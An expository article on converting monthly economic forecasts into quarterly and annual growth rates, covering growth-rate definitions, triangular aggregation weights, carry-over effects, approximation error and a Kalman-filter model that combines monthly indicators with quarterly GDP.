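# Temporal aggregation of forecasts: from monthly predictions to quarterly and annual growth rates

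## Levels, growth rates and forecasts at different frequencies

Temporal aggregation means turning values for short periods, such as months, into a value for a longer period, such as a quarter or a year. Economists do it constantly because much of the data they watch and predict is monthly (retail sales, industrial output, consumer prices), while governments and newspapers mostly quote quarterly or annual growth rates. In the European Commission's rules for quarterly national accounts, the emphasis is on growth rates and on whether growth is speeding up, slowing down or changing sign, while annual accounts give more room to levels and to the structure of the economy. A forecaster who has predicted each of the next twelve months must therefore convert those predictions into quarterly or annual growth rates before anyone can compare them with the official rates.

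Converting monthly predictions into quarterly and annual growth rates is partly simple arithmetic. It is harder because "growth" has several accepted definitions that require different calculations, and because errors in the monthly predictions may cancel or accumulate when the forecaster combines the months.

### Flows, stocks and indices

How to aggregate a series depends on what it measures. Buono, Elliott and colleagues (2018) define a flow as a measure of something per period of time and a stock as a measure at one point in time, in *ESS guidelines on temporal disaggregation, benchmarking and reconciliation*, a manual for Europe's official statisticians. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces, is a flow, and so are a shop's sales. The number of people in work on 31 December is a stock. An index, such as the consumer price index, gives the size of a variable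 relative to its value in a reference period, which statisticians usually set to 100.

The usual rule is to sum a flow, average an index, and take the last value in the period for a stock. The European Central Bank (ECB) builds these conversions into its public data portal, and the ECB's *Frequency aggregation* page describes how they turn monthly data into annual data. For example, the annual value of a stock is its December value.

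The annual figure for a stock variable can be either its year-end value or its average over the year. Mamingi's (2017) survey of the econometric literature, *Beauty and Ugliness of Aggregation over Time*, classifies the unemployment rate as a stock, but in July the ECB (2026) asked professional forecasters for its average over each calendar year. Insee, France's statistical institute, notes in *Year on year change and average* that the phrase "In 2006, salaried employment increased by..." can compare average employment in 2006 with the average for 2005, or employment on 31 December 2006 with employment a year earlier.

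Economists also use the terms inconsistently. Mamingi uses "temporal aggregation" only for summing or averaging, and "systematic sampling" for reading a stock at fixed dates, which other economists call skip sampling or end-of-period sampling. Many economists use "temporal aggregation" for both. The broad usage is handier for growth rates, because a forecaster may need both operations on the same series.

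Summing and averaging a period's values give the same growth rate. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2024) computes a year's GDP growth by dividing the sum of its four quarters by the sum of the previous year's four. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (Krüger and Plett, 2024) instead defines the year's level as the average of the four quarters, but the division by four cancels when one year's level is divided by the previous year's. The growth rate does depend on whether the calculation uses every month in the period or only the last one.

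### Kinds of growth rate

Statistical agencies label growth rates inconsistently, and the OECD's *Data and Metadata Reporting and Presentation Handbook* (2007) tries to standardise the labels. If Qₜ is the value in quarter t, growth on the previous quarter is Qₜ/Qₜ₋₁ − 1. Growth on the same quarter a year earlier, or year-on-year growth, is Qₜ/Qₜ₋₄ − 1. Annual growth is Yₜ/Yₜ₋₁ − 1, where Yₜ is the value for the whole of year t.

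Quarterly growth can also be expressed as an annualised rate, (Qₜ/Qₜ₋₁)⁴ − 1, which is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. The OECD advises against using this rate as a headline figure because it magnifies any irregular movement in the quarter. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis still publishes annualised growth, so the OECD warns readers of its GDP releases that its own quarterly figure for the United States, which is not annualised, differs from the bureau's.

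None of these formulas specifies how to calculate Q from the quarter's three monthly values. For example, a series might rise by one unit a month for six months, with months 1 to 3 as the first quarter and months 4 to 6 as the second.

| Month | Level | Growth on previous month, percent | Log growth × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | |
| 2 | 101 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 102 | 0.990 | 0.985 |
| 4 | 103 | 0.980 | 0.976 |
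| 5 | 104 | 0.971 | 0.966 |
| 6 | 105 | 0.962 | 0.957 |

The first quarter averages 101 and the second 104. Period-average growth, the growth of a period's average level over the previous period's average level, is therefore 104/101 − 1, or 2.97 percent. End-to-end growth compares only the last month of each quarter, and is 105/102 − 1, or 2.94 percent. Both calculations are correct, and either result may be called "quarterly growth".

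The gap is tiny here because the series climbs so steadily, but it can be large. *Calculating percent changes*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives the example of American consumer prices, which rose 6.5 percent from December 2021 to December 2022, while the average index for 2022 was 8.0 percent above the average for 2021. Most of the difference comes from price rises during 2021, which had left the index 2.9 percent above its 2021 average by December. Those earlier rises count towards period-average growth in 2022 but not towards the December-on-December figure.

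End-to-end growth can also be higher than annual-average growth. Growth from fourth quarter to fourth quarter is end-to-end, even though each quarter may itself be an average of three months. Lane (2026), in *Outlook for the euro area economy*, reported the ECB's September projections both ways. By annual averages, the export prices of the euro area's competitors rise 7.0 percent in 2026 and 3.0 percent in 2027. From fourth quarter to fourth quarter, they rise 8.5 percent and then 1.5 percent. The averages alone don't show how abruptly the projected price surge ends. The two rates can even have opposite signs. Insee gives the case of strong growth in one year and a small decline in the next, where the annual average can still rise in the second year while the year-on-year change is negative.

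The appropriate measure depends on the data and how they will be used. Insee associates comparisons between a date and the same date a year earlier with stocks, and considers annual averages more relevant to flows. The BLS leaves the choice to users, who should consider how the other data in their comparison are measured. Forecasters usually have no choice, because the forecast must use the same definition as the official figure.

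The last column of the table holds the quantity that most of the theory uses. The monthly log growth rate, g, is the change in the natural logarithm of the level:

gₜ = ln Xₜ − ln Xₜ₋₁ = ln(Xₜ/Xₜ₋₁)

The log growth rate, which is 100 times the change in the log, is close to the ordinary percentage change for small changes, as the table shows, but not for large ones. A 50 percent rise, for example, is a log growth rate of about 40.5. Log growth rates are useful because the monthly rates sum to the rate for the whole period. The BLS cautions that a twelve-month percentage change does not equal the sum of the monthly ones, and the same is true over three months. The percentage changes for months 4, 5 and 6 sum to 2.91, while the series grew 2.94 percent from month 3 to month 6. The three log growth rates sum to exactly 100 × ln(105/102), or about 2.899, which converts back to 2.94 percent.

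Log growth behaves like a flow, so three monthly growth forecasts add up to end-to-end growth over the quarter. Official GDP growth is instead a period-average figure, which also depends on growth inside the earlier quarter. Had the level stayed at 102 from month 3 onwards, second-quarter growth would still have been 0.99 percent by averages and zero end to end. To get period-average growth from monthly log growth, a forecaster needs triangular weights, which rise to 1 and fall again. Even these give only an approximation, because the log of a sum is not the sum of the logs. Buono and colleagues make the same point about official accounts, where the requirement that four quarters add up to the year becomes nonlinear once a statistician takes logarithms.

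### Forecasts and their errors

Suppose that at the end of month 3 in the table, when the latest level is 102, a forecaster predicts a level of 106 for month 6. The end of month 3 is the forecast origin. The horizon is the time from the origin to the end of the period being forecast, here three months. The level turns out to be 105, so the forecast error, the outcome minus the forecast, is −1. A negative error means that the forecast was too high.

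Krüger and Plett use the same definitions for annual GDP growth and count the horizon in weeks. A forecast from 1 July 2022 has a horizon of 26 weeks if it concerns growth in 2022 and 78 weeks if it concerns 2023. The year's GDP is still unknown at a horizon of zero, because no statistical office has the figure ready on 31 December. A nowcast is an estimate of the current period made before the official figure is published.

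We learn little about a forecaster from one error. If the same person makes four such forecasts, with errors of −1, 1, −1 and −1, the bias, or average error, is −0.5, so the forecasts are on average half a unit too high. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared errors, which is 1, and its square root, the RMSE, is also 1. The MSE is the sum of the squared bias, 0.25, and the variance of the errors around their average, 0.75. This split is useful when studying aggregation because a steady bias remains in an average however many months it covers, whereas scattered errors may offset each other.

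Forecasts also differ in whether the target period or the horizon stays fixed. A fixed-event forecast is for one given period, and forecasters revise it as that period approaches. A fixed-horizon forecast is always for a period the same distance ahead, so its target moves forward over time. The ECB's Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey that began in January 1999, collects both. According to the ECB's *Background on the survey of professional forecasters*, respondents give forecasts for the current calendar year and the next two, and for rolling horizons that start from the latest available data.

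The ECB (2023) illustrates the two formats with forecasts of euro area inflation. Fixed-event forecasts all have the same target, in this case inflation in 2016. The average forecast was 2.01 percent in the third quarter of 2011, 1.69 percent in early 2014, 1.06 percent in early 2015 and 0.25 percent by the second quarter of 2016. Fixed-horizon forecasts are for inflation twelve months ahead, so the target moves. The forecast made in the first quarter of 2014 was 1.35 percent for December 2014, and the one made a year later was 0.76 percent for December 2015. A change in this series therefore need not mean that forecasters have revised their expectations for either date.

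The formats can also differ in the kind of growth rate. In its survey, the ECB asks for calendar-year inflation as an annual average and for rolling-horizon inflation as a year-on-year rate. In the first quarter of 2016, the calendar-year forecast for 2016 was 0.74 percent, while the twelve-month-ahead forecast, for December 2016 over December 2015, was 1.15 percent. The two are compatible, since forecasters who expected inflation to pick up during the year would give a higher twelve-month-ahead figure.

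Calendar-year forecasts are easy to compare with other institutions' projections, but the ECB prefers rolling horizons for tracking perceptions of risk, because uncertainty about a calendar year shrinks as the year goes on. Estimating a twelve-month-ahead figure from calendar-year forecasts alone requires combining two of them, which loses some accuracy.

### Adding up countries and averaging forecasters

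Contemporaneous aggregation means adding up sectors, regions or countries within one period. *Forecasting Aggregated Time Series Variables* (Lütkepohl, 2010) covers it alongside temporal aggregation. People confuse the two partly because they raise a similar question, whether to forecast the parts or the total. But the parts of a country's GDP in one quarter are different industries in the same three months, whereas annual GDP adds up the output of the same economy at successive dates, and what happens in January affects the level in February.

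Both kinds were at work in the euro area in 2026. Output in Ireland contracted so strongly in the first quarter that, on the data then available, euro area GDP fell 0.2 percent on the previous quarter; without Ireland it would have grown 0.3 percent. That is aggregation across countries. Respondents to the July survey, the ECB reports, then cut their growth forecast for the whole of 2026 from 1.0 to 0.6 percent, mainly because of that one quarter. That is temporal aggregation, and how far a single bad quarter should pull down the year is a matter of the weights. (A later revision to the Irish data lifted the euro area figure for the quarter to 0.0 percent, so part of the cut may reverse.)

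The 0.6 percent is also an average across the survey's respondents. Economists usually call this forecast combination, and it is separate from temporal aggregation. The respondents are all predicting the same outcome, so the spread between their answers is disagreement about it. When one forecaster averages predictions for twelve months, each prediction is for a different outcome, and the spread may only mean that the forecaster expects the economy to change over the year.

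Two questions recur in temporal aggregation. The first is which weights convert monthly growth rates into the commonly quoted quarterly or annual rate, and how closely the result approximates the exact rate. The second is how the bias and MSE of the aggregate forecast depend on those of the monthly forecasts, and on the correlation between errors from one month to the next. Answering the second question helps a forecaster choose between aggregating monthly forecasts and forecasting the quarter or year directly.

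## How monthly growth rates combine into quarterly and annual ones

End-to-end growth, as the six-month example illustrated, is the plain sum of the monthly log growth rates. If g₄ is the rate from month 3 to month 4, and so on, then

ln X₆ − ln X₃ = g₄ + g₅ + g₆

Monthly log growth rates add up exactly to log growth over the whole period, however large the monthly changes are, because the levels in between cancel. December-on-December log growth, for example, is the sum of twelve monthly rates. To convert the sum to an ordinary growth rate, a forecaster takes its exponential and subtracts 1.

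Period-average growth compares the average level in one period with the average in an earlier period, so combining monthly log growth rates only approximates it. The approximation is very accurate in ordinary times but noticeably wrong during a collapse.

### The weights for a quarter

The approximation replaces the arithmetic mean of a quarter's three monthly levels with their geometric mean, the cube root of their product. The difference is small for levels of 103, 104 and 105, which have an arithmetic mean of 104 and a geometric mean of 103.997. The approximation makes the algebra easier because the log of a geometric mean is the average of the three logs. Mariano and Murasawa (2000), in *A New Coincident Index of Business Cycles*, used it to fit quarterly GDP into a monthly model of the US economy. Knüppel and Vladu (2016), in *Approximating Fixed-Horizon Forecasts Using Fixed-Event Forecasts*,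 think that Mariano and Murasawa were the first to use the resulting weights in the forecasting literature.

To get the growth of the geometric mean from the first quarter to the second, pair each month with the month three earlier:

⅓(ln X₆ − ln X₃) + ⅓(ln X₅ − ln X₂) + ⅓(ln X₄ − ln X₁)

Each bracket is end-to-end growth over three months, and therefore a sum of three monthly rates:

⅓(g₄ + g₅ + g₆) + ⅓(g₃ + g₄ + g₅) + ⅓(g₂ + g₃ + g₄)

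Now count. The rate for month 4 appears in all three brackets, the rates for months 3 and 5 in two, and the rates for months 2 and 6 in one. Quarterly growth is therefore approximately

⅓g₂ + ⅔g₃ + g₄ + ⅔g₅ + ⅓g₆

With the six levels from the example, the weighted sum is 2.9272 log points (a log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural log). The exact figure, 100 × ln(104/101), is 2.9270. Both round to 2.93 and convert to the 2.97 percent growth calculated from the averages.

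The weights also follow from which months each rise affects. A rise in month 3 lifts the level in that month and every later one. This raises the second quarter's average by the full amount and the first quarter's by a third, so growth between the quarters increases by ⅔ of the rise. A rise in month 5 lifts two of the second quarter's three months and none of the first quarter's, so its weight is also ⅔. A rise in month 1 lifts both quarters equally and does not affect growth between them, so the weights start at month 2.

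Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Predictability of output growth and inflation*, derive the annual weights without using a geometric mean, and their route makes it easier to see where the approximation comes in. Applied to a quarter, it starts from the exact ratio of the second quarter to the first, with every level written as growth since month 1:

exp(g₂ + g₃ + g₄) × [1 + exp(g₅) + exp(g₅ + g₆)] / [1 + exp(g₂) + exp(g₂ + g₃)]

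Next they replace exp(a) with 1 + a, which is accurate when a is close to zero. The upper bracket becomes 3 + 2g₅ + g₆ and the lower one 3 + 2g₂ + g₃. Finally they take logs and replace ln(3 + a) with ln 3 + a/3. Collecting terms gives the same five weights. Tödter (2010), in *How useful is the carry-over effect for short-term economic forecasting?*, derives the equivalent weights for quarters and years from ordinary percentage growth rates by dropping every product of two growth rates. All these derivations keep only the terms that are linear in growth, and there is only one linear approximation around zero growth, so they must give equivalent weights.

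### The general rule and the weights for a year

Nothing in the argument depends on a quarter having three months. Suppose the longer period has m months, and let k count backwards from the last month of the later period, so that k = 1 is that last month. Pairing each month with the one m months earlier gives m brackets of m growth rates each. The k-th rate from the end appears in k of them as far as k = m, and in 2m − k of them after that. Dividing by m gives

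w(k) = 1 − |k − m|/m, for k = 1, 2, …, 2m − 1

The weights sum to m, so if the economy grows at the same rate g every month, period-average growth is mg. This equals end-to-end growth, and in this case the formula is exact. The rule also works for other short periods. For annual growth, Krüger and Plett apply it to 103 weekly growth rates, with weights that sum to 52.

For annual growth computed from monthly data, m is 12 and the formula uses 23 monthly growth rates. Their weights rise from 1/12 in February of the earlier year to 1 in January of the later year, then fall back to 1/12 in December. The later year's weights sum to 6.5 and the earlier year's to 5.5, so nearly half of the total weight is on growth that occurred before the later year began.

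Patton and Timmermann also give a second set of annual weights, for a year whose level is the average of four quarterly readings, each taken in the last month of its quarter. A rise in February then lifts the March reading just as much as a rise in January does, so all three months of a quarter get the same weight. The weights go up and down in steps:

| Growth in | Earlier year, twelve monthly levels | Earlier year, four quarterly readings | Later year, twelve monthly levels | Later year, four quarterly readings |
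|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0 | 0 | 12/12 | 1 |
| February | 1/12 | 0 | 11/12 | 1 |
| March | 2/12 | 0 | 10/12 | 1 |
| April | 3/12 | 1/4 | 9/12 | 3/4 |
| May | 4/12 | 1/4 | 8/12 | 3/4 |
| June | 5/12 | 1/4 | 7/12 | 3/4 |
| July | 6/12 | 1/2 | 6/12 | 1/2 |
| August | 7/12 | 1/2 | 5/12 | 1/2 |
| September | 8/12 | 1/2 | 4/12 | 1/2 |
| October | 9/12 | 3/4 | 3/12 | 1/4 |
| November | 10/12 | 3/4 | 2/12 | 1/4 |
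| December | 11/12 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/4 |

Both sets of weights sum to 12, but a 1 percent rise in December adds about 0.08 percentage points to the year's growth with monthly levels and 0.25 points with quarterly readings.

A forecaster who predicts monthly GDP should use the smooth weights, because a quarter's GDP covers the output of all three months and the year is therefore the sum of twelve months. Applying ⅓, ⅔, 1, ⅔, ⅓ to get each quarter's growth, and then ¼, ½, ¾, 1, ¾, ½, ¼ to get the year's, produces the same 23 monthly weights. For instance, December's growth gets ¼ × ⅓, or 1/12. Patton and Timmermann use the stepped weights for GDP because the official year consists of four quarters, but those weights suit a series that refers to the end of each quarter, such as a headcount taken on the last day.

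Many published rates compare a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. Knüppel and Vladu get the weights for these by adding up four successive quarterly growth rates, each with its own five monthly weights. Where neighbouring quarters overlap, the weights sum to 1. The result has a long flat top:

⅓, ⅔, then ten months at 1, then ⅔, ⅓

In growth from the fourth quarter of one year to the fourth quarter of the next, the monthly growth rates for January to October of the second year get full weight. Those for November and December get ⅔ and ⅓, while those for November and December of the first year get ⅓ and ⅔. The second year's months therefore have a combined weight of 11 out of 12, compared with 6.5 out of 12 for growth in the calendar-year average.

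That difference explains why the two measures can disagree so much. In 2013 US GDP grew 2.2 percent by annual averages but 3.1 percent from fourth quarter to fourth quarter. Crump, Eusepi and colleagues (2014), in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York post *Data Insight*, prefer the fourth-quarter measure because it depends only on quarterly growth during the year. (This is not quite true of monthly growth, since one twelfth of the weight falls in the previous November and December.) They seem to be right if the aim is to describe what happened within a year. But the measure depends on the levels of just two quarters. If a strike or a statistical fluke lowers output by 1 percent in the final quarter alone, fourth-quarter growth falls by about 1 point and annual-average growth by only about a quarter of a point.

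### Carry-over

The weights on the earlier year are what economists call carry-over, or overhang. It is the annual growth that would result if the level stayed all year where it stood at the end of the previous year. With quarterly data, where q is growth on the previous quarter, Tödter splits annual growth into a part that the old year has already settled and a part still to come:

carry-over = ¼q₂ + ½q₃ + ¾q₄ (previous year)

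new growth = q₁ + ¾q₂ + ½q₃ + ¼q₄ (current year)

Suppose GDP grew 0.6 percent in each of the last three quarters of one year and then stayed flat throughout the next. Carry-over into the second year is 0.6 × (¼ + ½ + ¾), or 0.9 percent, and new growth is zero. Newspapers would report annual growth of 0.9 percent for the second year, although end-to-end growth would be zero.

US quarterly growth rates are usually annualised, which makes them roughly four times as large. Their weights are therefore a quarter of those on non-annualised rates. The economics site EconoFact lists these smaller weights, which start at 1/16.

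Carry-over can also be calculated without the weights. The ECB's *The carry-over effect on annual average real GDP growth in 2005* (2005) defines it from GDP levels, as the percentage gap between fourth-quarter GDP and the average for the same year. In mid-January 2005, forecasters in a survey expected euro area GDP to have grown 0.4 percent in the last quarter of 2004, which implied a carry-over of 0.6 points into 2005. After a weaker first official estimate, the carry-over was only 0.4 points, which by itself made most forecasts for 2005 about 0.2 points too high. Because fourth-quarter growth has a weight of ¾, it only has to be about a quarter of a point weaker than expected to lower the carry-over by that much.

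A forecaster can update the calculation as each quarter's data arrive. Insee's *Growth overhang* defines the overhang in this rolling way, with the level held at the last known quarter until the end of the year. Tödter follows German GDP through the financial crisis and calculates the overhang for 2009 both from levels and from weighted percentage growth rates:

| Latest known quarter | Growth on previous quarter, percent | Overhang for 2009 from levels, percent | Overhang for 2009 from weighted growth rates, percent |
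|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 Q2 | −0.57 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| 2008 Q3 | −0.32 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 2008 Q4 | −2.44 | −2.14 | −2.13 |
| 2009 Q1 | −3.52 | −5.58 | −5.65 |
| 2009 Q2 | 0.44 | −5.27 | −5.32 |
| 2009 Q3 | 0.73 | −4.92 | −4.95 |
| 2009 Q4 | 0.18 | −4.88 | −4.91 |

German GDP grew in each of the last three quarters of 2009 but fell by nearly 5 percent for the year as a whole. By the end of March the overhang was already −5.58 percent, and the growth that followed had too little weight to change it much. Tödter found a dictionary of business terms that mistakenly treats carry-over as the minimum growth rate for the year. The table provides a counterexample, since the carry-over into 2009 was −2.14 percent and annual growth was far lower.

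Full weight on the first quarter also accounts for the 0.4 points that professional forecasters cut from their euro area growth forecast for 2026. If first-quarter growth was 0.4 points weaker than they had assumed and they left their forecasts for later quarters unchanged, their annual forecast would fall by the same amount. A 0.4-point shortfall in the fourth quarter would have lowered annual growth by only 0.1 points. The later upward revision to first-quarter growth would add 0.2 points back to the annual figure.

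These figures assume that the drop in output is permanent. If second-quarter growth makes up the full 0.4 points, it adds ¾ of that, or 0.3 points, back to annual growth, so the year loses only 0.1 points. The weights can't determine whether a bad quarter is a lasting drop in the level of output or a temporary one, so the forecaster has to decide.

Large swings in output leave large carry-overs. Belgian output at the end of 2020 was so far above the average for that pandemic year that 2021 would have shown growth of 2.4 percent even if output had not risen any further, according to KBC's *Pandemic also ‘infects’ Belgian economic growth rates*. Carry-over can also make annual and quarterly growth move in opposite directions. ING's *Quarterly to annual GDP growth* forecast that annual growth in the euro area would slow from 1.4 percent in 2025 to 1.1 percent in 2026, although the bank expected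 quarterly growth to pick up towards the end of 2026. ING attributed this to a smaller carry-over from 2025 and to calendar effects (differences in the number of working days). The weights account for the carry-over but not for the calendar effects.

The same split works for a quarter if monthly figures exist. Carry-over into a quarter is ⅓ of growth in the second month of the previous quarter plus ⅔ of growth in its third month. Forsells and Gareis (2022), in *Carry-over effects and intra-quarter GDP growth*, estimated monthly GDP for the euro area from industrial, construction and services output. They split GDP growth of 0.8 percent in the second quarter of 2022 into 0.4 points of carry-over from the first quarter and 0.4 points of growth within the second. For the third quarter, they split growth of 0.2 percent into a carry-over of 0.3 points and a decline of 0.1 points within the quarter.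 So the economy had probably begun to shrink while quarterly growth was still positive. They warn that the monthly indicators are volatile and that agencies often revise them, and a revision could easily erase a decline of 0.1 points.

### How large the approximation error is

Patton and Timmermann tested the annual weights on 10,000 simulated samples of 24 monthly growth rates, each rate drawn independently from a uniform distribution between −5 and +5 percent. For each sample, they compared exact annual growth with the weighted sum. The R-squared, the share of the variation in exact growth that the weighted sum accounts for, was 0.9950 with the smooth weights and 0.9949 with the stepped ones. The best possible weights for the same data, estimated by regression, gave only 0.9951 and 0.9949. Widening the range of monthly growth to between −10 and +10 percent lowered the R-squared to 0.98,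 and narrowing it to between −2.5 and +2.5 percent raised it to 0.999.

Even with an R-squared of 0.995, the typical error in annual growth is nearly 0.6 percentage points, because annual growth in the main simulation has a standard deviation of about 8 points and half a percent of its variation is unexplained. That would be a large error for a GDP forecast, but the simulation's monthly swings of up to 5 percent are much larger than GDP's usual swings.

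A forecaster can also remove most of the error by taking the exponential of the weighted sum. Patton and Timmermann compare a sum of log growth rates with an ordinary percentage, and the two differ by roughly half the square of the growth rate. At 8 log points, for example, the ordinary rate is 8.33 percent. With a standard deviation of 8 points, this difference alone is large enough to produce almost all of the unexplained variation.

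What remains is the error from using the geometric mean. An arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean of the same numbers, and the more the levels vary within the period, the further apart the two means are. In logs the gap is close to half the variance of the log levels within the period. Growth compares two periods, so

exact log growth − weighted sum ≈ ½ × (variance of log levels in the later period − variance in the earlier period)

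If the level varies about equally in both periods, the two gaps cancel, so the approximation works well for a steadily growing economy, even a fast-growing one. It works badly when the level varies much more in one period than in the other.

A severe case has six monthly levels of 100, 100, 100, 100, 80 and 90. The quarterly averages are 100 and 90, so exact growth is −10 percent, or −10.54 log points. Monthly growth is zero except in month 5 (−22.31 log points) and month 6 (+11.78). The weighted sum is ⅔ × (−22.31) + ⅓ × 11.78, or −10.95 log points. This is 0.41 log points too low, almost exactly the error the variance formula gives. The sum converts to −10.37 percent. Reading −10.95 as a percentage would more than double the error. Applying the same weights to ordinary percentage changes (−20 and +12.5) gives −9.17 percent, which is 0.83 percentage points too high.

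The error changes sign once the level stabilizes. If the level stays at 90 for the next three months, exact quarterly growth is zero, but the weighted sum is +0.41. The errors therefore cancel over several quarters. They are also smaller for annual growth. If the level is 100 in every month of two years except two months of the second year, when it is 80 and 90, exact annual growth is −2.5 percent and the weighted sum converts to −2.7 percent.

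Germany's crisis was milder than this at the quarterly frequency. Tödter's weighted percentage rates gave −4.91 percent for 2009, against an exact −4.88. Weighting log growth rates from the same GDP levels and converting the result back also gives −4.88. For quarterly GDP, the approximation is therefore close even in a historic recession, at least when the level falls and stays down. It is less accurate when the level falls suddenly and rebounds within a few months, as it did in many economies in 2020.

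### Aggregating levels exactly

A forecaster who has monthly levels can calculate growth exactly instead of using the approximation. The forecaster adds up the predicted log growth rates month by month, then multiplies the last known level by the exponential of each running total to get the level for each future month. The next step is to average the levels in each period, using actual figures for past months, and divide the later average by the earlier one. This is as easy in a spreadsheet as applying the weights. The exact method is the better default whenever the levels are available, and the approximation is hard to justify in a year with large swings.

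Even then, the result may not match the official figure exactly because, as Tödter notes, quarterly figures adjusted for seasonal and calendar effects may not sum to the unadjusted annual figure.

The weights are still useful where a method requires a linear formula. Mariano and Murasawa's model, for example, requires one because standard methods for estimating unobserved monthly growth assume linear relations. The weights also show how much each month contributed to the year's growth, which is hard to see from a ratio of two sums.

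Exact aggregation is more complicated when the forecasts are in logs, because the exponential of the mean log is below the mean level whenever the future level is uncertain. Suppose the level is 100 now, and next year its log will be either 0.2 higher or 0.2 lower, with equal probability. The mean forecast of the log is no change, and its exponential gives a level of 100. But the two possible levels are 122.1 and 81.9, and their mean is 102.0. The difference arises because the exponential curves upwards, so an upward surprise in the log adds more to the level than an equal downward surprise takes away.

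If the errors in the log forecast are normally distributed with variance V, the correction multiplies the level by exp(V/2). It is usually tiny. With independent monthly growth errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, it raises the level forecast for twelve months ahead by about 0.015 percent. With a standard deviation of 3 points, it raises that forecast by about 0.5 percent and the forecast of annual-average growth for the coming year by about 0.3 points. The correction is therefore worth making for volatile series and for forecasts in a crisis. A forecaster who wants the median level of a single month should leave it out, since with symmetric errors the exponential of the mean log is already the median. Leaving it out does not generally give the median for a quarter or a year, because an average of monthly medians is not in general the median of the average.

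When the earlier period must also be forecast, as in a prediction of growth in the year after next, correcting each level is not enough, because the mean of a ratio differs from the ratio of the means. The usual remedy is to simulate many paths for the monthly levels, calculate exact growth along each path, and average the results.

All of this assumes that monthly levels exist. For GDP in most countries they don't, so a statistician has to estimate them from the quarterly totals. If the model is in logs and uses the geometric-mean approximation, the estimated months will not add up to the published quarterly total. Proietti and Moauro (2006), in *Dynamic factor analysis with non-linear temporal aggregation constraints*, solve this by repeated approximation. They start with a guess at the monthly log levels and replace the exponential with its tangent at that guess. This makes the problem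 linear, so a standard algorithm can estimate the months. The estimates become the next guess, and the process repeats until they stop changing. The tangent then meets the exponential at the estimates themselves, so the three monthly levels sum to the quarterly total within whatever tolerance the user sets.

Proietti and Moauro applied the method to US data from 1946 to early 2003 and obtained a monthly GDP series consistent with the quarterly figures. The procedure finds the most likely path of the logs, so they added half the variance before taking the exponential to convert their index of economic activity to levels. Proietti later extended the exact treatment to the euro area, where monthly GDP also has to be consistent with its main components.

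For most of those years the exact method can have made little difference to American growth rates. In a quarter with steady growth of 1 percent a month, which is very fast, the arithmetic and geometric means differ by only about 0.003 percent. The sample ends long before 2020, so it contains no collapse and rebound that would make the simpler approximation noticeably less accurate. The exact method is useful mainly to a statistical office that publishes monthly GDP, since its users will add up the months and expect the total to match the quarterly figure.

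## Estimating monthly growth from quarterly and monthly data together

When a country publishes GDP only once a quarter, a forecaster can estimate its monthly growth by combining GDP with monthly series such as employment and industrial production. The quarterly GDP figures limit what the months can add up to, and the monthly series give some idea of how growth was spread within the quarter. The UK needs no such estimate because its statistical office, the ONS, publishes GDP every month. It reported growth of 0.5 percent for February 2026.

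### A monthly model with quarterly GDP in it

In their August 2000 draft, Mariano and Murasawa treat quarterly GDP as a monthly series with two of every three values missing. They combine it with four monthly US indicators: employment on nonagricultural payrolls, personal income less transfer payments, industrial production, and manufacturing and trade sales. The data run from January 1959 to December 1998, and they express each series as 100 times its log change.

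The model assumes that monthly GDP growth exists although nobody observes it, and splits it into three parts:

gₜ = μ + fₜ + uₜ

Here μ is average monthly growth, f is a common factor that also moves the four indicators, and u is the part of growth specific to GDP. Growth in indicator i has the same form, except that the factor has a coefficient, or loading, βᵢ:

xᵢₜ = μᵢ + βᵢfₜ + uᵢₜ

GDP's own loading is fixed at 1, so the factor is in units of monthly GDP growth. A fraction φ of the factor's value carries over into the next month, and a new shock v is added:

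fₜ = φfₜ₋₁ + vₜ

Each specific part depends in a similar way on its own two previous values. The last piece is the measurement equation, which connects the monthly growth that nobody sees to the quarterly growth q that the statistical office publishes. It contains the five weights from the previous section:

qₜ = ⅓gₜ + ⅔gₜ₋₁ + gₜ₋₂ + ⅔gₜ₋₃ + ⅓gₜ₋₄

This equation holds in every month, but q is available only when t is the last month of a quarter. The weights are known, so the equation has no coefficients to estimate.

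### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter is a standard procedure for estimating unobserved quantities from data that arrive over time. Each month it predicts these quantities from last month's estimates and calculates what the new data should be if the prediction is right. When the data arrive, it adjusts its estimates by a fraction of the difference between the actual and predicted values. This fraction, known as the gain, is larger when the prediction was uncertain and smaller when the data are noisy.

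In a month without a GDP figure, the filter updates its estimates from the four indicators alone. In the last month of a quarter, it also uses GDP growth, which depends on five monthly growth rates, so an unexpected GDP figure changes the estimates for all five.

In symbols, the unobserved quantities form a list called the state, s. It holds the latest five monthly values of the factor and of each of the five specific parts, 30 numbers in all. Five months are necessary because the measurement equation reaches back that far. The model then takes the form

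sₜ = F sₜ₋₁ + G vₜ

yₜ = μ + H sₜ

where F moves the state forward by a month, v now holds all the new shocks, and y holds the data. The GDP row of H contains ⅓, ⅔, 1, ⅔, ⅓ twice, once for the factor and once for GDP's specific part. Write ŝ(t|t−1) for the estimate of month t's state from data up to month t − 1, and P for the variances and covariances of its errors. The prediction step is

ŝ(t|t−1) = F ŝ(t−1|t−1)

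and the update is

ŝ(t|t) = ŝ(t|t−1) + B [yₜ − μ − H ŝ(t|t−1)], with gain B = PHᵀ(HPHᵀ + W)⁻¹

W is the variance of any pure noise in the data, and it is zero in the last month of a quarter. In the other months, Mariano and Murasawa put an artificial value of zero where GDP growth is missing, set the GDP rows of μ and H to zero, and give the artificial value a noise variance of 1. The filter then treats this value as noise unrelated to the economy, so it doesn't affect the estimate of the state. This programming convenience lets a standard filter run every month and changes the likelihood (the probability of the data, given the model's coefficients) only by a constant. A computer can then search for the coefficients with the highest likelihood as if no data were missing.

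As a simplified example of how the gain works, suppose that GDP growth turns out 0.19 points higher than predicted, and that the errors in the five monthly growth rates had equal variances and were uncorrelated. The update then raises the five rates by 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.03 points. Multiplied by their weights, these changes are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to the 0.19-point prediction error. In the full model, the two earliest rates would usually change less, because the previous quarter's GDP has already reduced the uncertainty about them.

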